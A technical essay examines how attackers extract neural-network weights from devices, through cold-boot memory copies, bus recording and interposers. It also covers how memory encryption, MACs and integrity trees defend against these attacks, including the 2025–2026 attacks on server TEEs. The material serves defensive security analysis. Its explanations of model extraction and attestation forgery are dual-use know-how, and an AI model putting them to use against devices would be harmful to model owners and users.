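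The networks stored each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, which works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, eight give an exponent e, and the last 23 give a fraction f between 0 and 1. The value is ±(1 + f) × 2^(e − 127).

Take a weight of 0.15625. This is 1.25 × 2⁻³, so f is 0.25 and e is 124, or 01111100 in binary. The effect of a single wrong bit depends on where it is:

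| Wrong bit | Change | Value read back |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.15625 |
| Last bit of the fraction | 0 to 1 | 0.156250015 |
| Second bit of the fraction | 1 to 0 | 0.125 |
| Sixth bit of the exponent | 1 to 0 | 0.0098 |
| Second bit of the exponent | 1 to 0 | 0.0000000000000000000085 |
| First bit of the exponent | 0 to 1 | about 5 × 10³⁷ |

The error in the last row would ruin the network, because a single weight that large overwhelms the effect of all the others. If the original weight is between 1 and 2, the same error gives infinity or an invalid number, and the network may produce no usable output. Values this extreme are easy to spot, unlike errors in the fraction, which usually do little harm.

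The worst error occurs when the first exponent bit of a weight between −2 and 2, which is always 0, changes to 1. On the Pi, changes from 0 to 1 were about 30 times rarer than changes from 1 to 0. When a 1 in the exponent decays to 0, the weight shrinks, often to almost nothing, which effectively removes one of the network's many connections.

A neural network usually still works with small errors in its copied weights. Each unit adds up many inputs multiplied by weights, so one slightly wrong weight changes the total only a little. An image classifier picks the category with the highest score, so a small change in the scores alters the answer only if two categories were nearly tied. An encryption key does not tolerate small errors, because ciphers are designed so that any change to the key scrambles the whole result.

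### Two problems in the paper

In DeepFreeze, Won and colleagues repeatedly call the Pi's main memory SRAM, but it appears to be DRAM. Won and Bhasin, from the same laboratory, list 512 MB of SDRAM, a type of DRAM, for the same model of board. The only on-chip memory they list is two caches, of 16 KB and 128 KB. Their cold-boot attack on the larger cache failed because the board initialises it at start-up. DeepFreeze is therefore not evidence against defences that decrypt a model only in on-chip SRAM.

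The error rates are also hard to reconcile. The paper gives the probability that a stored 1 turns into a 0 as 0.00027%, and the probability of the reverse as 0.000009%. Even if all 32 bits of every weight were ones, this would damage at most about 0.009% of the weights, less than a quarter of the reported 0.04%.

The two figures may describe copies of different quality. The bit-error rates match the best result that Won and Bhasin measured on this type of board. But when Won and Bhasin stored a picture in the memory, 0.28% of its bits were wrong even in the best case, which is about a thousand times as many. Or the repairs in DeepFreeze may have introduced some errors, since the researchers adjusted all weights with implausibly large or small values, and a few of these may have been correct. Either rate is low enough for the small networks to keep working, but the two rates would give very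 different estimates of the damage to a larger model.

### Copies with more errors

Attackers may not always get such a clean copy. Won and colleagues modeled worse conditions using error probabilities from the 2008 study by Halderman and colleagues, which were 1% for a stored 1 and 0.1% for a stored 0. If ones and zeros are equally common, about one weight in six has at least one wrong bit. Accuracy fell by as much as 70% in relative terms, which would reduce a network from 80% correct to 24%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

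The researchers reversed most of this loss by retraining the damaged copies with knowledge distillation, a method in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. Each damaged copy learned from the original, which was still working on the victim's device. Instead of the original training data, the attacker could use similar, unlabelled photos. With 10,000 of them, the better of two variants cut the loss to between 0.03 and 0.08 for the six CIFAR-10 networks. With 5,000, the largest remaining loss was 0.14. The method requires the device to reveal the network's score for every category, not only its final answer.

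The damaged weights were still useful as a starting point for training. Three of the networks had a loss of 0.34 to 0.36 when the researchers trained them from scratch on part of the original training data, using only the recovered architecture. Starting from the damaged weights, with the same amount of data, gave a loss of 0.04 to 0.07.

Many developers take a public network and train only its last layers for their own purpose, so an attacker needs to recover only those layers. Won and colleagues tested this with three larger image networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18. After retraining, the networks lost between 0.03 and 0.10 of their accuracy.

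### What an attacker can do with the copy

An attacker with a working copy can use the network without paying for it and can prepare adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool it. Won and colleagues tested these on one of the CIFAR-10 networks. With the low-error copy, 97.66% of the adversarial examples worked on both the copy and the original. With the retrained high-error copy, the share was about 82% for subtle changes to the images and 89% for stronger ones.

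The paper describes the examples as transferring from the original to the copy, but an attacker needs them to transfer from the copy to the original. Two networks this similar probably behave much the same in both directions, but testing the direction an attacker would use would have been better. Such examples could affect devices that the attacker has never touched. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) similarly argues that knowledge of one exposed model on a networked device helps an attacker fool the models on other devices, even if their weights remain hidden.

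The copies were much less useful for model inversion, which tries to reconstruct training data from a network. Won and colleagues generated images from low-error copies and had the original network classify them. Accuracy averaged about 0.48, compared with 0.91 for images generated from the original weights. Individual results ranged from 0 to 0.87, depending on which bits were wrong. Errors in the copy therefore offer some protection for the training data, but it isn't dependable, because an attacker could get a copy that works almost as well as the original weights.

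### Phones and language models

DeepFreeze used one cheap board with old hardware and small image classifiers, and left larger networks to future work. No one seems to have since published a replication or a similar attack on a network in a phone. A July 2026 survey of attacks on AI in mobile apps (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, *SoK*) lists several ways to steal models, but no cold-boot attack. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), a November study of attacks that measure power consumption, nobody had yet recovered all the layers of a realistically complex model from a device of this kind. DeepFreeze recovered every layer, but only of simple networks.

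Its results may not apply directly to a language model on a phone. The Llama weights in the earlier example take up 8 bits each. In common 8-bit formats, weights are whole numbers without an exponent, so a wrong bit cannot make a weight extremely large. But groups of these weights share a scaling factor, and an error in that factor changes every weight in the group.

Forensic researchers have recovered larger models from memory images without errors. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann et al., 2024) recovered 30 networks with up to 94 million weights, and the copies tested performed exactly like the originals. This required combining images of main memory with images of the graphics processor's separate memory, a component that phones do not have. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev et al., 2026) recovered 21 models, including Llama 3, along with the code needed to run them.

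Neither study used a cold-boot attack. Both worked with common Python-based frameworks, while phone apps typically run their models with other software, such as Google's LiteRT or Apple's Core ML. Still, the studies show that an intact memory image can be enough to rebuild a language model. The 2026 paper specifies that this applies only when the hardware does not encrypt the memory.

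## How memory encryption works

A chip can keep a model secret in DRAM by encrypting data as it leaves the chip and decrypting it as it returns. The circuit that does this, called an encryption engine, is between the processor's on-chip memory and the memory bus. Intel (2026) describes a version for its server processors that encrypts all of a machine's memory.

Suppose a processor has computed some activations that no longer fit on the chip. It writes them to DRAM in three steps:

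1. The processor passes the activations to the engine in blocks, usually of 64 bytes.
2. The engine encrypts each block with a key that it keeps on the chip.
3. The memory controller sends the resulting ciphertext over the bus, and the DRAM stores it.

When the next layer of the network needs those activations, the controller requests the block and the ciphertext travels back over the bus. The engine decrypts it and passes the plaintext to the processor. Someone reading the DRAM chips or the bus gets only ciphertext.

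Software does not need to change, because data inside the SoC is still plaintext. But the engine decrypts whatever the controller fetches, so malware or a peripheral using DMA still receives plaintext if the access controls allow its request. Encryption therefore complements TrustZone and the IOMMU rather than replacing them.

### Direct encryption and its repetitions

AES, the usual cipher for this purpose, turns 16 bytes of plaintext into 16 bytes of ciphertext. The simplest way to encrypt memory is to cut each block into 16-byte pieces and apply AES to each one separately. With P for the plaintext, C for the ciphertext and K for the key:

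C = AES_K(P)

Encrypting every piece of data in the same way with the same key hides each piece's value but not whether two pieces are equal. Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* that identical plaintexts always produce identical ciphertexts, which exposes patterns in the data. Activations are a bad case because many networks replace every negative value with zero, which leaves long runs of zeros. Every all-zero piece would have the same ciphertext, so an attacker could locate the zeros without knowing the key.

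### Mixing in the address

AES-XTS, the mode that Intel and AMD use for large memories, removes most of these repetitions by making the result depend on the address. The engine encrypts the address with a second key to get a value called the tweak, T, which differs for each 16-byte piece. It then combines the tweak with the data before and after encryption:

C = AES_K(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Zeros at two different addresses now have unrelated ciphertexts. The method needs no extra storage, because the processor always has the address it is reading.

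AES-XTS is still deterministic, so the same data at the same address under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. Intel therefore says it works best against an attacker who sees the ciphertext only once, as in a cold-boot attack. An attacker who can watch a memory location over time can build a dictionary of its ciphertexts, which is most useful when the location takes only a few different values.

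For a loaded model, the weakness affects activations more than weights. The weights don't change while the model is in use, so reading their ciphertext again reveals nothing new. But a network may write activations to the same addresses each time it runs. If a 16-byte block has the same ciphertext after two runs, it held the same activations both times. Intel suggests that software add random values to sensitive data. These values take up space, and they have to change with every write, because adding them just once would only make the dictionary larger.

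Even protection against an attacker who reads memory only once depends on using the tweak correctly. Hygon, a Chinese processor maker, sells server chips with a TEE called CSV, which encrypts the memory of virtual machines. Peng, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Shadows in Cipher Spaces*, found that CSV's encryption engine used the same tweak for all four pieces of a 64-byte block. Identical pieces within a block therefore had identical ciphertexts, as with direct encryption.

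The researchers exploited this to log in to a protected virtual machine with a wrong password, by replacing pieces of ciphertext, and to reconstruct training images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a single copy of the encrypted memory. According to their *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* (2025), the third version of CSV prevents the replacement of ciphertext but still has the repeated tweak. They had no access to a machine with that version, so they simulated the image recovery on the second version.

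Pictures of digits are unusually vulnerable to this attack because they are mostly blank background. Trained weights rarely contain the same 16 bytes twice in a row, so the flaw would probably reveal much less about them. Still, the attack needs only a single copy of memory, which is what a cold-boot attacker gets, and correct use of AES-XTS would have hidden these repetitions.

### Counter mode

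Counter mode also hides repetitions over time. Each block has a version number, a counter that changes with every write, and the engine encrypts the address and version number instead of the data:

C = P ⊕ AES_K(address, version number)

*MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) describes how the engine uses the output of AES, called a pad. To write a block, the engine raises the block's version number by one, computes the pad and XORs it with the data. To read the block, it looks up the version number from the latest write, computes the same pad and XORs it with the ciphertext to recover the data. A 64-byte block needs four pads, one for each 16-byte piece, so the input to AES also includes the piece's position within the block.

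Counter mode can be faster than AES-XTS because the pad doesn't depend on the data. The engine can start computing the pad as soon as the processor requests a block, while the DRAM is still fetching the data. Yitbarek and colleagues simulated an AES circuit that produced a pad in 5.4 nanoseconds, even with a manufacturing process that was already old in 2017. DDR4 memory takes at least 12.5 nanoseconds to respond, so the pad would normally be ready first and only the XOR would remain. Under the heaviest traffic, the circuit would have added at most 1.3 nanoseconds.

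With AES-XTS, decryption can start only when the ciphertext arrives. In *Counter-light Memory Encryption*, Wang, Kotra and colleagues (2024) measured the resulting delay at 10 nanoseconds per memory access on an Intel server processor. Programs that accessed memory in an irregular order ran at 91% of their normal speed on average. A neural network should slow down less, because it reads its weights in a predictable order and the processor can request them early.

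Throughput could be a bigger problem for a neural network. The circuit that Yitbarek and colleagues simulated could process 39 GB per second, so a phone that reads weights at 60 GB per second would need two. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2020) gives an average of only about 8 GB per second for published engines, so the same phone would need eight. These figures come from different circuits, and they show how much the slowdown from encryption depends on the chip area a manufacturer is willing to give it.

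### Why a version number must never repeat

Counter mode is secure only if the engine never uses a pad twice. Suppose an 8-bit activation is 58 in one run of a network and 59 in the next. In hexadecimal, these values are 3A and 3B. If the engine writes both to the same address with the same version number, both get the same pad, here 5C:

| | Hexadecimal | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| First plaintext | 3A | 00111010 |
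| Second plaintext | 3B | 00111011 |
| Pad used for both | 5C | 01011100 |
| First ciphertext | 66 | 01100110 |
| Second ciphertext | 67 | 01100111 |
| XOR of the ciphertexts | 01 | 00000001 |
| XOR of the plaintexts | 01 | 00000001 |

The last two rows are equal because the pad cancels out. An attacker who records 66 and 67 learns that the two activations differ only in their last bit, without knowing the pad or the key. If the attacker also knows one of the activations, they can calculate the other. Intel's memory scramblers had a similar weakness, since an attacker who knew part of the original contents could recover the stream that hid the rest.

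With a new version number, the second write gets an unrelated pad. If that pad is A1, the second ciphertext is 9A. An attacker who XORs 66 and 9A gets FC, but cannot learn anything about the activations from it because the two unknown pads do not cancel.

Yitbarek and colleagues proposed replacing scramblers with counter-mode encryption that uses no version numbers, so each address keeps the same pad until the next restart. This needs no extra storage and protects against a cold-boot attack, since one copy of memory contains only one ciphertext per pad. It fails against an attacker who records bus traffic, because every new write to an address reuses its pad.

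A version number also has a largest value, and the engine must change its key before the number passes that value and starts again. The first version of Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a TEE that protects selected parts of a program, used 56-bit version numbers. Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, calculated that using them all would take about eight years of continuous writing at the hardware's full speed.

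Zuo and colleagues note that chips generally store version numbers unencrypted in DRAM, because the numbers are useless to an attacker without the key. But the engine must verify them, because if an attacker restores an old version number, the next write may reuse an old pad. *Streamlining Integrity Tree Updates for Secure Persistent Non-Volatile Memory* (2020) therefore treats integrity checks as necessary for secrecy in counter mode, not only for detecting tampering. AES-XTS avoids this problem because it doesn't use version numbers.

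### Detecting altered data

Encryption alone does not stop an attacker from changing data. In counter mode, flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. If an attacker changes the stored byte in the example from 66 to 67, the processor reads 3B instead of 3A. The attacker needs neither the key nor the original value. With AES-XTS, the same change would randomly alter about half the bits in the 16-byte piece, as Wang, Kotra and colleagues explain. This is harder to exploit, but the processor would still compute with wrong data.

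A message authentication code (MAC) reveals such changes. When the engine writes a block, it uses a secret key to calculate a short checksum, which it stores with the block:

MAC = H_K(C, address, version number)

H is a function whose output nobody can predict without the key. When the engine reads the block, it repeats the calculation and compares the results. Including the address also lets the engine detect whether someone has moved a valid block elsewhere in memory.

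An attacker can still try to guess a MAC. SGX originally used 56-bit MACs, so a random guess had about a one in 72 quadrillion chance of being correct. After a wrong guess, the engine discarded the data and blocked all access to memory until the computer restarted with new keys. Gueron estimated that even at a thousand attempts per second, success would take about two million years on average. Intel's newer servers offer MACs of about 28 bits, which a random guess matches about once in 268 million attempts.

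The shorter MACs fit into the space that server memory has for error-correcting codes, so they add no memory traffic, but they weaken error correction. Phone memory generally lacks this space, so a phone would have to store MACs in ordinary DRAM and fetch them over the same bus as the weights.

### Replay and integrity trees

A MAC does not guarantee that memory returns the latest data written, a property called freshness. In a replay attack, an attacker records a block together with its MAC and version number, waits until the processor has overwritten all three, and then puts the old ones back. The old MAC is correct for the old data, so the check succeeds.

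*SecDDR* (Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2022) describes two forms of physical attack. In the first, the attacker intercepts traffic on the bus or inside a memory module. In the second, the attacker removes a module and plugs it back in later, which relies on remanence, as a cold-boot attack does.

SGX measures a protected program as it loads and can then prove to others which program is running. Gueron explains that SGX had to prevent replay because an attacker could otherwise load a forged program, record its encrypted code, load the real program and then replace its code with the recording. The processor would still report that the real program was running. If a company sent the key to its model only to a program that passed this check, the forged program could obtain the key.

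The chip could prevent replay by keeping every version number in its own memory, but there are too many. An integrity tree protects them with a few kilobytes on the chip. In SGX, it worked like this:

- Each data block had a MAC that depended on its version number.
- Eight version numbers shared a 64-byte block in DRAM, with a MAC that depended on all eight and on a counter one level up.
- Eight of those counters shared another block, which was protected by a counter on the next level, and so on.
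- The counters at the top, called the root, were in SRAM on the chip.

On every write, the engine increased the version number and the counter above it at each level of the tree, then recalculated the MACs. An attacker could restore old data, its old version number and even the old counters above it, but could not reach the root. The root changed with every write, so at some level an old MAC would be checked against a counter that had since changed, and the check would fail.

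The tree only needs to cover the version numbers, because a MAC that depends on a fresh version number can be correct only for fresh data. The engine has to check the existing version numbers before it updates them, because it calculates one MAC for all eight. Otherwise, an attacker could put back the old version number of a neighbouring block just before a write, and the engine would calculate a valid new MAC that covers it.

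To check a block all the way to the root, SGX had to read six blocks from DRAM instead of one. It kept recently used version numbers and counters in a small cache, which could cut this to two. Gueron measured the slowdown on ten inputs to a program that plays Go. It ranged from 2.2% to 14% and averaged 5.5%.

### What the extra data costs

The version numbers and MACs take up much more space than the tree. A 56-bit version number and a 56-bit MAC are 7 bytes each, so together they add 14 bytes to each 64-byte block, or about 22%. For an 8 GB model, that is 1.75 GB, not counting the tree.

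| Extra data in DRAM | Share of the data | For an 8 GB model |
|---|---|---|
| 7-byte version number per 64 bytes | 11% | 0.875 GB |
| 7-byte version number and 7-byte MAC per 64 bytes | 22% | 1.75 GB |
| The same, with each rounded up to 8 bytes | 25% | 2 GB |
| One 8-byte MAC per 512 bytes, no stored version numbers | 1.6% | 0.125 GB |

SGX used the layout in the third row. It reserved 128 MB of memory, of which programs could use 96 MB. Version numbers and MACs took 24 MB, the tree took about 1.7 MB, and the rest was mostly unused gaps. The root took 4 KB of SRAM. With the same layout, an 8 GB model would need a tree of about 146 MB, and the tree would need two more levels to keep the root at 4 KB.

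The extra data also uses bandwidth. On a bus that carries 60 GB per second, fetching the version numbers and MACs would lower the limit for an 8 GB language model from about 7.5 tokens per second to about 6.2. With one 8-byte MAC per 512 bytes, the limit would be about 7.4.

With larger blocks, the processor must read all 512 bytes to check any of them. This wastes time in a program that needs only a few scattered bytes, but a neural network reads its weights in long stretches. An accelerator doesn't need to store the version numbers, because it can compute them from a few counters on the chip, as Hua and colleagues and *GuardNN* (2020) propose.

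General-purpose processors cannot predict their writes in this way, but they can store version numbers more compactly by letting neighbouring blocks share most of the digits. According to Wang, Kotra and colleagues, this reduces the space for version numbers and the tree to 1.6–3.2% of memory, not counting the MACs. The processor still has to fetch the version numbers, which slows programs that access memory irregularly.

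Processor makers have mostly chosen not to use version numbers and integrity trees. Intel and AMD dropped both when they extended encryption to all of a server's memory, leaving the memory unprotected against physical replay. In 2025, researchers exploited this gap with an interposer called Battering RAM, which could corrupt or replay encrypted memory (The Hacker News, 2025).

Recent proposals try to close the gap with less overhead. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues propose encrypting the MACs differently for each transfer over the bus, so that an attacker could not reuse a recorded one. In their simulations, this came within 1% of the speed of encryption alone, but it requires new circuits in the memory chips. In *Counters and Nonces for Mitigating Ciphertext Side Channels*, Peters, Alich and colleagues (2026) aim to stop ciphertexts from repeating by storing version numbers or random values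 in the space for error-correcting codes. They report a slowdown of about 2%. Neither design would be easy to use in phones, since both rely on the extra error-correction storage in server memory.

### Which protection answers which attack

| What the attacker does | Property needed | What provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies memory once, as in a cold-boot attack | Secrecy | AES-XTS or counter mode, even without version numbers |
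| Records the bus over time | Secrecy across repeated writes | Counter mode with version numbers that never repeat |
| Changes data or moves it to another address | Integrity | A MAC that covers the data and its address |
| Puts old data back at the same address | Freshness | An integrity tree, or version numbers kept or calculated on the chip |
| Observes which addresses the processor uses | None of these | Encryption does not hide addresses |

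Protecting memory against a cold-boot copy therefore requires only encryption with a key that never leaves the chip. A phone maker could do this without using any DRAM for version numbers, MACs or integrity trees.

The key also has to change at every restart. In a cold-boot attack on a phone, the phone's own processor reads the memory. If the engine still had the old key, it would decrypt the weights still in memory for whatever software ran next. Yitbarek and colleagues found that some PCs with Intel's DDR4 scrambler had this weakness because their start-up firmware did not reset the scrambling keys. SGX avoided the problem by generating random keys at each start. Intel's newer engines derive their keys from a secret built into the chip and a value that changes with each restart.

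## Reading the memory bus, and the 2025 attacks on encrypted server memory

Encrypting memory with a new key at every restart makes a cold-boot copy useless. But an attacker connected to the memory bus doesn't need a restart and can observe memory traffic while the device is running.

Unlike a cold-boot copy, a recording of the bus shows each value as it passes, its address, whether the processor was reading or writing, and the order of these accesses. It therefore includes data that the processor later overwrote, such as the activations of a network's early layers. The observer can also wait for secrets to cross the bus, and Colp and colleagues point out that restarting a device is enough to make the processor load them again.

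An attacker can read data on the bus only when it enters or leaves the chip, which is the main limitation of this method. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) list this as a difficulty of their attack in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, because a request goes to DRAM only if the processor's caches do not hold the data. A key of a few bytes can stay in a cache for a long time, but the weights in the Llama example cross the bus again for every token. On a phone with unencrypted DRAM, a complete recording of about 0.13 seconds of bus traffic would therefore contain almost the whole model.

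Encrypting the data does not hide the addresses. Lee and colleagues attacked hardware enclaves whose memory was encrypted, and they learned secrets from the pattern of addresses alone. For a neural network, such a pattern can reveal how the layers are arranged.

### Peripherals that read memory directly

A DMA attack also works on a running device, but the attacker goes through a peripheral instead of tapping the memory wires. Colp and colleagues list FireWire, PCI Express and Thunderbolt among the connections that have allowed it. Memory encryption does not stop this attack, so an IOMMU or TrustZone has to block it.

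A malicious peripheral can fool an IOMMU by impersonating a genuine one, so Colp and colleagues recommend blocking every DMA device from memory that holds secrets. This works for a disk key, which only the processor cores need, but not for a model on an NPU, because the NPU uses DMA to fetch the weights. The phone has to give only the NPU access to that memory, so the protection depends on software setting the permissions correctly.

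Neither mechanism controls the wires between the SoC and the DRAM. Colp and colleagues noted in 2015 that someone who could send commands over those wires would bypass both. A DRAM hardware expert they consulted thought such an attack was possible but very hard. The attacker would have to overpower the signals already on the bus, risk destroying the memory controller, and spend at least several hundred thousand dollars.

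### Three attacks on servers

An interposer avoids the problem of overpowering the bus because the signals have to pass through it. In 2025, three studies used interposers to attack servers with encrypted memory.

Their targets were the TEEs that cloud companies offer to customers who don't want to trust the owner of the computer. Besides Intel's SGX, these include Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines. Researchers including Daniel Genkin of Georgia Tech attacked SGX in WireTap, then extended the work to newer servers in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues). The third attack, Battering RAM, came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham.

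| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Targets | SGX | SGX, SEV-SNP | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| Use of the bus | Passive (reads) | Active (interferes) | Passive (reads) |
| Reported hardware cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Other access needed | Control of the operating system | Privileged software on the server | Control of the operating system's kernel |
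| What the researchers obtained | A key for signing SGX attestations | Protected data on Intel; undetected changes to virtual machines on AMD | A key for forging SGX and TDX attestations, and keys from protected programs |

In attestation, a TEE proves which program it is running by producing a signed report, and the customer checks the signature before sending any secrets. Anyone who has the signing key can produce valid reports for programs running outside a TEE.

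Chuang and colleagues obtained such a key from an Intel server that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. They used it to attack services that rely on attestation, including BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. A dishonest BuilderNet operator could have read secret settings and traded ahead of users without detection.

They also showed that an operator could present the attestation of an NVIDIA graphics processor in a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection. This result matters most for neural networks because if a company sent its weights or a user sent a prompt to such a machine, the operator could read them unencrypted in ordinary memory.

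Besides allowing forged attestation, the attack exposed the whole network of Secret, a blockchain platform that promises confidential contracts. The researchers extracted a private key from one SGX program and used it to get the master key that all of Secret's validating computers share. A model that ships to every customer has the same weakness, since one compromised device is enough to expose it.

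On AMD's Zen 5 servers, a feature called Ciphertext Hiding stops the software that manages virtual machines from reading their encrypted memory. It does not stop an attacker from reading the encrypted data on the memory bus, and Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on these servers too. They attacked OpenSSL, which used a constant-time method, designed so that its running time does not depend on the key. This did not prevent the attack, because the keys leaked through the ciphertexts.

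Although the equipment only observed memory traffic passively, the researchers also needed control of the kernel. With DDR5, these TEEs can be turned on only if an Intel server has at least 16 memory channels in use, and the equipment could observe only one. The researchers used the kernel to get the data they wanted onto that channel when they could record it. An outsider with only an interposer and access to the server room could not have done the same.

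### Why encryption did not prevent the attacks

Nobody broke AES or read the memory key out of the processor. WireTap and TEE.fail exploited the fact that the servers' encryption is deterministic.

Suppose a program keeps a setting at one address, where the whole encrypted block can have only two values, "on" and "off". The observer sees two ciphertexts alternate. Once the observer learns which one means "on", they can read the setting from then on without the key. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice published the day the attack became public, describes the attack as building this kind of dictionary, which matches ciphertexts to their values.

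A dictionary works poorly for weights because a 16-byte piece holds sixteen 8-bit weights, which have more than 10³⁸ possible combinations. These attacks therefore threaten an encrypted model mainly by exposing the small secrets that protect it, such as the key that decrypts its file or the key used to sign attestations.

Battering RAM relied on a different gap, the lack of freshness protection, which meant the processor accepted old ciphertext as current. Memory addresses normally lead to separate locations in the DRAM, but the interposer made two lead to the same one, an effect called aliasing. This let the attacker reach protected ciphertext through an unprotected address and replace it with old ciphertext.

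Some of the same researchers had used aliasing in a 2024 attack called BadRAM, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. On Intel servers, the firmware now checks for aliases before it enables the TEEs. Battering RAM passed such checks because its aliases appeared only after the server had started.

The original SGX for personal computers resisted both kinds of attack because it had version numbers and an integrity tree. But it covered at most 512 MB, and Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up these protections to encrypt as much as 1 TB on servers, a change they call a step back. Intel told them that it cannot change the memory encryption engine of existing processors by updating their microcode, the processors' internal instructions. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting the damage from these attacks, calls waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic. It also notes that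 Intel has discontinued the older SGX, partly because of performance.

A phone with 16 GB of DRAM has only a sixty-fourth of the memory that Intel wanted to cover, so the argument based on memory size is weaker for phones. The bandwidth overhead remains, and language models are particularly sensitive to it.

### What integrity checks would change

Intel's April 2026 paper on memory protection says what the optional MACs on its newer servers achieve against a physical attacker:

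| Protection against physical attacks | Without MACs | With MACs |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Partial | Partial |
| Integrity | No | Partial |
| Replay | No | No |

Secrecy is only partial in both columns because the encryption is deterministic. MACs do not protect against a passive observer, who alters nothing. They should stop the simple form of Battering RAM, because its interposer can restore old data but not the old MAC, which the server stores among its error-correction bits. A more capable interposer could in theory restore both.

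De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *DDRop*, a follow-up from September. They built an active DDR5 interposer that drops selected writes, so the memory keeps its old contents and the processor later reads them as if they were new. An ordinary MAC offers no defence because the old data stays where it was and its old MAC should still match. The processor would need something like a version number to detect the missing update.

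DDRop affects TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX. On TDX, the researchers used it to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestation reports. The attacker needs control of the server but does not need a bug in the virtual machine, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The earlier DDR5 work required bulky equipment and a slower memory bus that someone might notice. The device built by De Meulemeester and colleagues works at the memory's normal speed and takes minutes to install.

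### How cheap the attacks really are

Chuang and colleagues' setup for attacking the memory bus cost less than $1,000. They cite a figure of about $170,000 from Lee and colleagues, which they call vastly overestimated. Before 2025, people who defended server TEEs could argue that bus attacks needed an expensive laboratory.

That comparison is fair in that both setups monitored the bus, but the researchers kept the price low by buying old equipment second-hand and observing a single channel. Battering RAM's €50 is harder to compare with the older figure, because its interposer redirects memory requests and does not have to record gigabytes of traffic. It does show that the 2015 estimate of several hundred thousand dollars for an active attack no longer holds for a server with memory in sockets.

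These prices cover only hardware, not the time experts spent developing the attacks. Repeating a published attack takes less expert time.

### The dispute over physical attacks

Neither manufacturer treated the findings as flaws it had to fix. Intel said TEE.fail did not change its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its response to Battering RAM, places the attack outside the published threat model for SEV-SNP and announces no plans for mitigations. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position on TEE.fail.

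The companies had stated these limits before the attacks. They designed server TEEs for data centres, where guards and locked rooms keep strangers away from the machines. The large cloud providers protect their hardware well, and Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) acknowledges that this makes a TEE.fail attack on their servers much harder.

The researchers reply that many customers use TEEs because they do not trust the operator. On some blockchain networks, anyone can add a computer from anywhere if it passes attestation, so the person with physical access may be the attacker. Genkin told Wombatech's source that users do not know where the hardware is. KU Leuven adds that even in a proper data centre, maintenance staff or a government could get to the motherboard. The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *New Attacks Against Secure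 Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

Schneier overstates what Intel and AMD promised, since both had excluded these attacks in writing. But the exclusion is easy to miss in a product advertised as protecting data from the cloud provider. Attestation makes this worse, because a valid report shows that the processor is genuine but not who can open the server's case.

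Chuang and colleagues report that some services have since begun to check where a server is, or to accept only particular processors known to be in secure buildings. These measures make sense for servers, but they don't help protect a model on a phone, because the customer has the phone. A phone maker that declared physical attacks out of scope would be ignoring attacks by the customer, the person the model's owner most wants to hide the weights from.

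### From servers to phones

The server attacks depended on memory modules in sockets. An attacker could remove a module, put the interposer in the slot and plug the module into the interposer. Phones have no such slot because their LPDDR memory is soldered to the board or stacked on the processor. LPDDR also uses different signals from the DDR4 and DDR5 in servers, so the published devices would not work in a phone even if they fitted.

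Stacking is the greater obstacle of the two because it puts the connections between two packages, where a probe cannot easily reach them. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021), a survey, found little research on stacked chips of any kind. Side-channel attacks infer secrets from measurements such as power consumption, and the survey found only two published ones against stacked chips. One targeted the processor of the iPhone 4, which was more than ten years old by 2021. The other worked only because the device could run part of its start-up with the stack partly taken apart. The survey found no successful attack that induced faults in a stacked system from a modern phone.

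The same survey mentions a home-made platform from 2017 intended to read and change data travelling between a processor and its memory, in preparation for fault attacks on stacked chips. There is no known public demonstration of an interposer on a current phone's memory, and the 2026 follow-up, DDRop, also concerns servers.

The lack of a demonstrated attack on phones is weak evidence that they are safe. Researchers target servers because server makers advertise encrypted memory, and that claim can be tested. The makers of most phones make no such claim about DRAM. Estimates of the cost of attacking servers also seemed reassuringly high until researchers tried to build the equipment cheaply.

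A phone with unencrypted DRAM would be easier to attack than a server in one respect, because the weights would cross the bus as plaintext. An observer would only need to record them while the app ran normally. The server attacks had to get past encryption, which required control of the kernel or other privileged software. On a phone, the difficulty is almost entirely mechanical. It is probably smaller on cheaper phones and single-board computers whose memory sits beside the processor, because the wires run across the circuit board.

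Encrypting the DRAM, even deterministically, would remove that advantage because weights are so hard to guess from a dictionary. The server attacks show that the most likely weak point of such a design would be its keys. Keys leaked from protected programs because data from calculations that used them was written to DRAM, and that data could take only a limited number of values. A phone can avoid this by keeping both the keys and the calculations that use them on the chip.

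## Keeping DRAM encrypted and computing in on-chip SRAM

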